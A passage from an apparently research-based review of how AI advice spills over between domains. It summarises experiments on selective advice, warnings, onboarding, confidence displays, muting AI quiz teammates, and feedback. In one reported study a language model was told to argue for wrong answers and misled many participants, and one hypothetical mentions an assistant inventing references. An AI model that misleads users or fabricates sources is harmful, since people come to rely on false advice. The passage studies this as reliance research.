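A system can give no advice in a person's strong domain, so that it neither contradicts her there nor copies her mistakes. Other remedies leave the advice unchanged but tell the user more about it, for instance by warning her where the AI fails. Researchers have tested most of these remedies within a single task, so there is little direct evidence of how they affect spillover between unrelated domains.

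### Giving advice only where people need it

Suppose the general practitioner's complementary aid offers no diagnosis when a patient seems to have a common illness. She never sees its mistakes on flu, so she can't follow them, and they can't discourage her from using it for epilepsy. If she uses it for 80% of rare cases, the team reaches the same 87% as in the earlier example without spillover.

Withholding advice on common illnesses does deprive her of some useful corrections. Suppose she diagnoses 90% of these cases correctly, the aid diagnoses 70% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. In every 100 cases, the aid would be right in 7 of the 10 she gets wrong, but it would also wrongly contradict her in 27 others, and she would have to tell the good corrections from the bad. Withholding advice would also remove any contrast effect, because she could no longer see that rare illnesses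 are the aid's speciality.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested both selective advice and advice aimed at people's weaker domains. Their 1,083 online participants each made hiring decisions on 25 fictional applicants, one at a time. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All engineering applicants were good, so engineering was the participants' strong domain. They were much less certain about sales, where 60% of applicants were good, and communications, where 40% were.

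The predictive algorithm gave the advice most likely to be right for all applicants of a type. The complementary algorithm gave the advice most likely to be right for sales and communications applicants, on the assumption that participants would hire engineers anyway. Two "triage" versions gave no advice on types B and C.

| Algorithm | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions |
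|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no advice | no advice | no advice | no advice | 69.5% |
| Predictive | don't hire | hire | hire | hire | 76.2% |
| Complementary | don't hire | hire | hire | don't hire | 81.6% |
| Triage | don't hire | no advice | hire | hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | don't hire | no advice | hire | don't hire | 80.1% |

An algorithm that gave advice on every applicant had the best result, although its lead over complementary triage could be due to chance. *Designing AI That Keeps Human Decision-Makers in Mind* (McDowell, 2025), a summary from Stanford's business school, describes the winning algorithm as recommending selectively, but this fits the triage versions better.

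The complementary algorithm advised against hiring some good engineers, and participants frequently overrode it. They still benefited from it outside their strong domain, despite its errors within it. But they had a clearer explanation of those errors than most products give. A note beside each recommendation reminded them that the algorithm did not know the role, so they could see why it went wrong on engineers and that it might still be useful for sales.

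Participants made poor use of missing advice. With complementary triage, a perfectly rational participant would have made only one mistake in 25 decisions, partly because missing advice meant that the applicant was type B or C, but real participants made about five. Many had not fully understood their algorithm, as 376 of the 961 who had one got at least one question about it wrong. The experiment also couldn't test what happens when an AI gives no advice in the strong domain, because the algorithm had no information about who was an engineer.

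In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), 1,096 participants estimated the risk that real defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. For each case, participants first made an estimate alone. Software then showed them an algorithm's estimate only if it predicted that this estimate would be more accurate than theirs, which happened in 37% of cases.

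In Noti and Chen's experiment, software showed some participants an algorithm's estimate only in selected cases. When that estimate differed from their own, these participants switched to exactly the algorithm's figure 73.5% of the time, compared with 30.5% in a group that always saw it. The rate was almost as high (68.3%) when the software chose the cases at random, so better selection explains little of the difference. Noti and Chen suggest that people value advice more when it is scarce. On a scale where 1 is perfect, accuracy was 0.781 with selective advice, 0.770 with constant advice and 0.719 with none. It was only 0.755 with random advice, so greater willingness to follow advice was not enough by itself to beat constant advice.

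People may take missing advice as approval. The published rates imply that in about a fifth of the cases where the software showed no advice, the algorithm's estimate was better than the participant's. Selective advice also made one kind of error less common and another more common than constant advice did, so whether it is an improvement depends on which error matters more. It reduced the share of harmless defendants whom participants rated as high-risk from 38% to 23%, but raised the share of actual violators whom they rated as low-risk from 42% to 51%.

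### Telling people where the AI fails

A warning tells users which parts of an AI's advice to distrust without hiding any of it. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested such warnings with 225 online workers, who each spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. The simulated AI correctly classified 95% of ordinary items but only 40% and 20% of items in two weak groups, such as pictures of similar woodpeckers. Some workers saw the AI's accuracy for a weak group whenever an item from that group appeared.

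Workers with warnings outperformed workers without any AI by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. They did no better on satellite images, where unaided workers already scored about 90%. But the paper reports no significant overall advantage over workers who had the AI without warnings. The warnings helped most clearly with the woodpeckers, which people could tell apart once they knew not to trust the AI.

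On fake reviews, the warnings did not improve accuracy on the items that carried them. Unaided workers were right only 56% of the time, so their own judgment was little help when they distrusted the AI. An AI that is right 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question is wrong 80% of the time, so workers could have done well by reversing its answer, but few seem to have done so. Warnings are therefore most useful where people can do the task themselves, which suits complementary AI because its mistakes fall mostly in its user's strong domain.

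Cabrera and colleagues found signs that warning people about an AI's weakness in one domain can make them rely on it more elsewhere. On ordinary reviews, which carried no warning, workers with the AI beat unaided workers by about 14 points when no warnings were used in the task and 21 points when they were. The paper doesn't report this difference as significant, but it attributes much of the warnings' benefit to workers relying more on the AI for items without a warning. Workers may have taken the absence of a warning as a guarantee that the AI was right. That was safe here, because the AI got only one of the 20 ordinary items wrong, but it would be dangerous if the developer had missed a weakness.

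Training teaches people the same information before they start work. Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built software that finds groups of cases where people rely on an AI too much or too little and describes each group in words, for example as clear, uncongested highways at night. In each lesson, a person tries an example, learns whether she and the AI were right, and sees how both perform on that kind of case.

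When people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images, training raised their accuracy with the AI from 77.2% to 82.6%. Adding an instruction during the test about whether to use the AI halved the gain, leaving accuracy at 79.9%.

A second experiment comes closer to testing reliance across domains. Participants answered questions from 14 academic subjects with help from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was unusually good at five subjects and unusually bad at five others. Training did not improve accuracy, which was 75.0% without it and 74.4% with it. Both groups had already seen a card describing the AI's performance, so the comparison measures only what training added to the card. GPT-3.5 also explained its answers and sometimes responded that it couldn't answer, which may have given untrained participants enough warning of when not to rely on it.

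*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) investigated why training people to recognize a model's weak spots had failed. The weak spots existed, but automatic methods often missed them. In the paper's user study, teaching people known weak spots helped them predict when the model would fail but did not make their joint answers more accurate. Someone who correctly distrusts an AI's algebra may still be unable to solve the equation.

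Stronger models have fewer weak spots for users to learn. Stringham and colleagues counted a school mathematics skill as a weak spot if a model got at least a third of its problems wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 38% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%. One warning is easier to remember than five, but it prevents fewer mistakes. Both models are far behind today's, whose remaining errors may be harder to describe in a short list.

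### Showing who is more likely to be right

A system can compare the user with the AI on each case, so she doesn't have to remember where the AI is weak. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) did this in *Who Should I Trust* for a single task, predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Their software inferred rules from a few of each participant's decisions and let her correct the rules. It then estimated her chance of being right on a case from how accurately the rules predicted the incomes of people similar to the one she was judging.

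An experiment with 293 participants tested several ways of using this estimate. People working alone were right 72.1% of the time, and the AI was right 70% of the time. Showing people only the AI's confidence left their accuracy at 72.0%. Showing the person's estimated chance of being right beside the AI's raised it to 75.8%. Accuracy reached 76.7% when the system made people answer first wherever they were more likely to be right than the AI, and 75.4% when it withheld the AI's answer in those cases. Only making people answer first produced a statistically significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence alone.

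The improvement came mainly from people rejecting wrong advice. It depended on them believing the estimates, but of the 59 who saw both figures, 14 doubted that software could estimate their ability and 15 ignored the figures. Another 5 lost confidence when their own figure was low, which could be harmful if the estimate is wrong.

Ma and colleagues suspected that people whose system withheld some of the AI's answers had also learned to use the AI too little. When the AI was right despite low confidence, this group did worse than people who saw its confidence. But the system often hid the AI's answer in those cases, which could explain the result by itself. When the AI was more likely to be right and gave correct advice, the group did about as well as the other two groups with the new designs. So there is no clear sign that withholding advice in some cases made people rely less on the AI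 in the rest.

In other work, showing the AI's probability alone has been less useful. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved 24.6% of the problems in a task called RAVEN on their own and 53.5% to 60.5% with an AI's prediction. Adding probabilities, explanations or heatmaps did not improve their results significantly further. People shown probabilities recovered from 37.5% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 16.2% for people shown written explanations, but the differences between the displays just missed statistical significance.

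### Delegating unseen answers and judging visible ones

Seeing an AI's answer may help people decide whether to follow it. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI agents built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, an AI could answer for the team before its human teammates had seen the answer. A wrong answer could cost points, so the team could mute an AI for the rest of the game. On other questions, the players agreed on their own answer, then saw two AI answers with explanations and confidence ratings before choosing the team's answer.

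Muting required players to judge answers they had not yet seen. It increased the estimated score of eight of the nine teams, but only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment and 73% came too late. These timing figures may be unreliable, because the paper also reports that teams muted 3.4 questions too early on average, which doesn't fit with most decisions being late.

Teams did well when they could see the AIs' answers. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% initially to 81.7% after revision, higher than the 77.6% of questions on which at least one of the two AIs was right. Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time, and missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct one. The two parts of the contest used different questions and rules, so seeing the AIs' answers may not be the only reason the results differed.

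A drawback of seeing two answers was that teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time when one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other was right. The confidence ratings helped little because they were barely better than chance at identifying the right answer when people and AI disagreed.

The players muted AIs up to 30% more often on subjects that were difficult for AIs, such as music and spatial reasoning, but let them answer on literature and military history. But recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of muting, and each game had its own theme, so teams may only have been reacting to errors they had just seen. The contest therefore doesn't show whether mistakes in one topic affected reliance in the next.

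Players still saw a muted AI's suggestions on the questions where the team had the final say, so they could stop trusting an AI to answer alone without losing its knowledge. Gor and colleagues recommend similar controls for separate topics but did not test one. With such a control, the physician in the example could switch off an aid for flu and keep it for epilepsy.

### A separate assistant for each domain

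If people judge an assistant as a whole, a developer could present it as several assistants, each with its own name and speciality. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes how human teams keep track of "who knows what", which psychologists call transactive memory. In a software team, for instance, people learn which colleague to ask about which component. Separate assistants could make it easier to keep track of AI's strengths in a similar way.

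The evidence is indirect. In the smart-home experiment by Lopez and colleagues, separate voices protected people's stated trust from spillover. But there was no spillover in people's use of the automation even with a single voice, so the experiment couldn't show that separate voices protect reliance.

In the quiz contest, teams chose two AIs before each round from a pool of agents with uninformative nicknames. Teams had no performance records at first, yet at the in-person tournament the order in which they chose agents correlated at 0.76 with the points the agents earned. The online correlation was 0.57, which could be due to chance because there were only eight agents. Players can evidently track several AIs separately, but these agents were different systems. Neither experiment presented the same complementary AI under one name to some people and two names to others, then compared how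 often each group used it in their weak domain.

Separate names might not stop spillover, since people sometimes hold one system's errors against another. The names could also mislead if the same model is behind both a "flu assistant" and an "epilepsy assistant", because they would make a physician who catches one inventing references less likely to check the other.

### Feedback and practice

People can't learn where an AI is better if they never find out who was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed questions about science, logic and probability with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for the correct answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-correct model persuaded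 them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the always-correct model persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%.

In the first experiment, participants began with four questions they had answered confidently and ended with one they had been unsure about. Feedback on the first four changed how much they relied on the model for the last. This was sensible because all the questions came from the same set, so a model that had been wrong four times was likely to be wrong again. But a complementary AI can be wrong just as often in its user's strong domain and still be right in the weak one. Feedback from only the strong domain could then lead the user to rely on it too little in the weak one.

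She also needs results from her weak domain, with a separate record for each domain. Even then, good results may not fully restore her reliance on the model. Participants relied heavily on the model from the start, and their reliance fell after errors but didn't grow much after correct answers.

Practice helped in the quiz contest. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right answer 27% of the time at first and 75% in later rounds. Some of the improvement may have come from teams choosing better AI teammates, or from weaker teams being eliminated before the final rounds. Players also got quick feedback on difficult questions, which physicians treating rare diseases seldom get.

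It is less clear whether spillover itself fades. In a 2026 experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people carried a difference of about 5 points into a new task and then revised their expectations too slowly. If a starting belief counts as much as nine past answers, as in the earlier example, roughly 3 to 4 of those 5 points would remain after ten trials with feedback, compared with a little over 2 under Bayes' rule. By this estimate, spillover fades slowly, and only while people keep seeing the AI's results in the second task.

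Practice also changes where people need help, as it did for the raters studied by Jain and colleagues. A system that uses a person's old weaknesses to decide when to withhold advice or give warnings would eventually do so in the wrong places.
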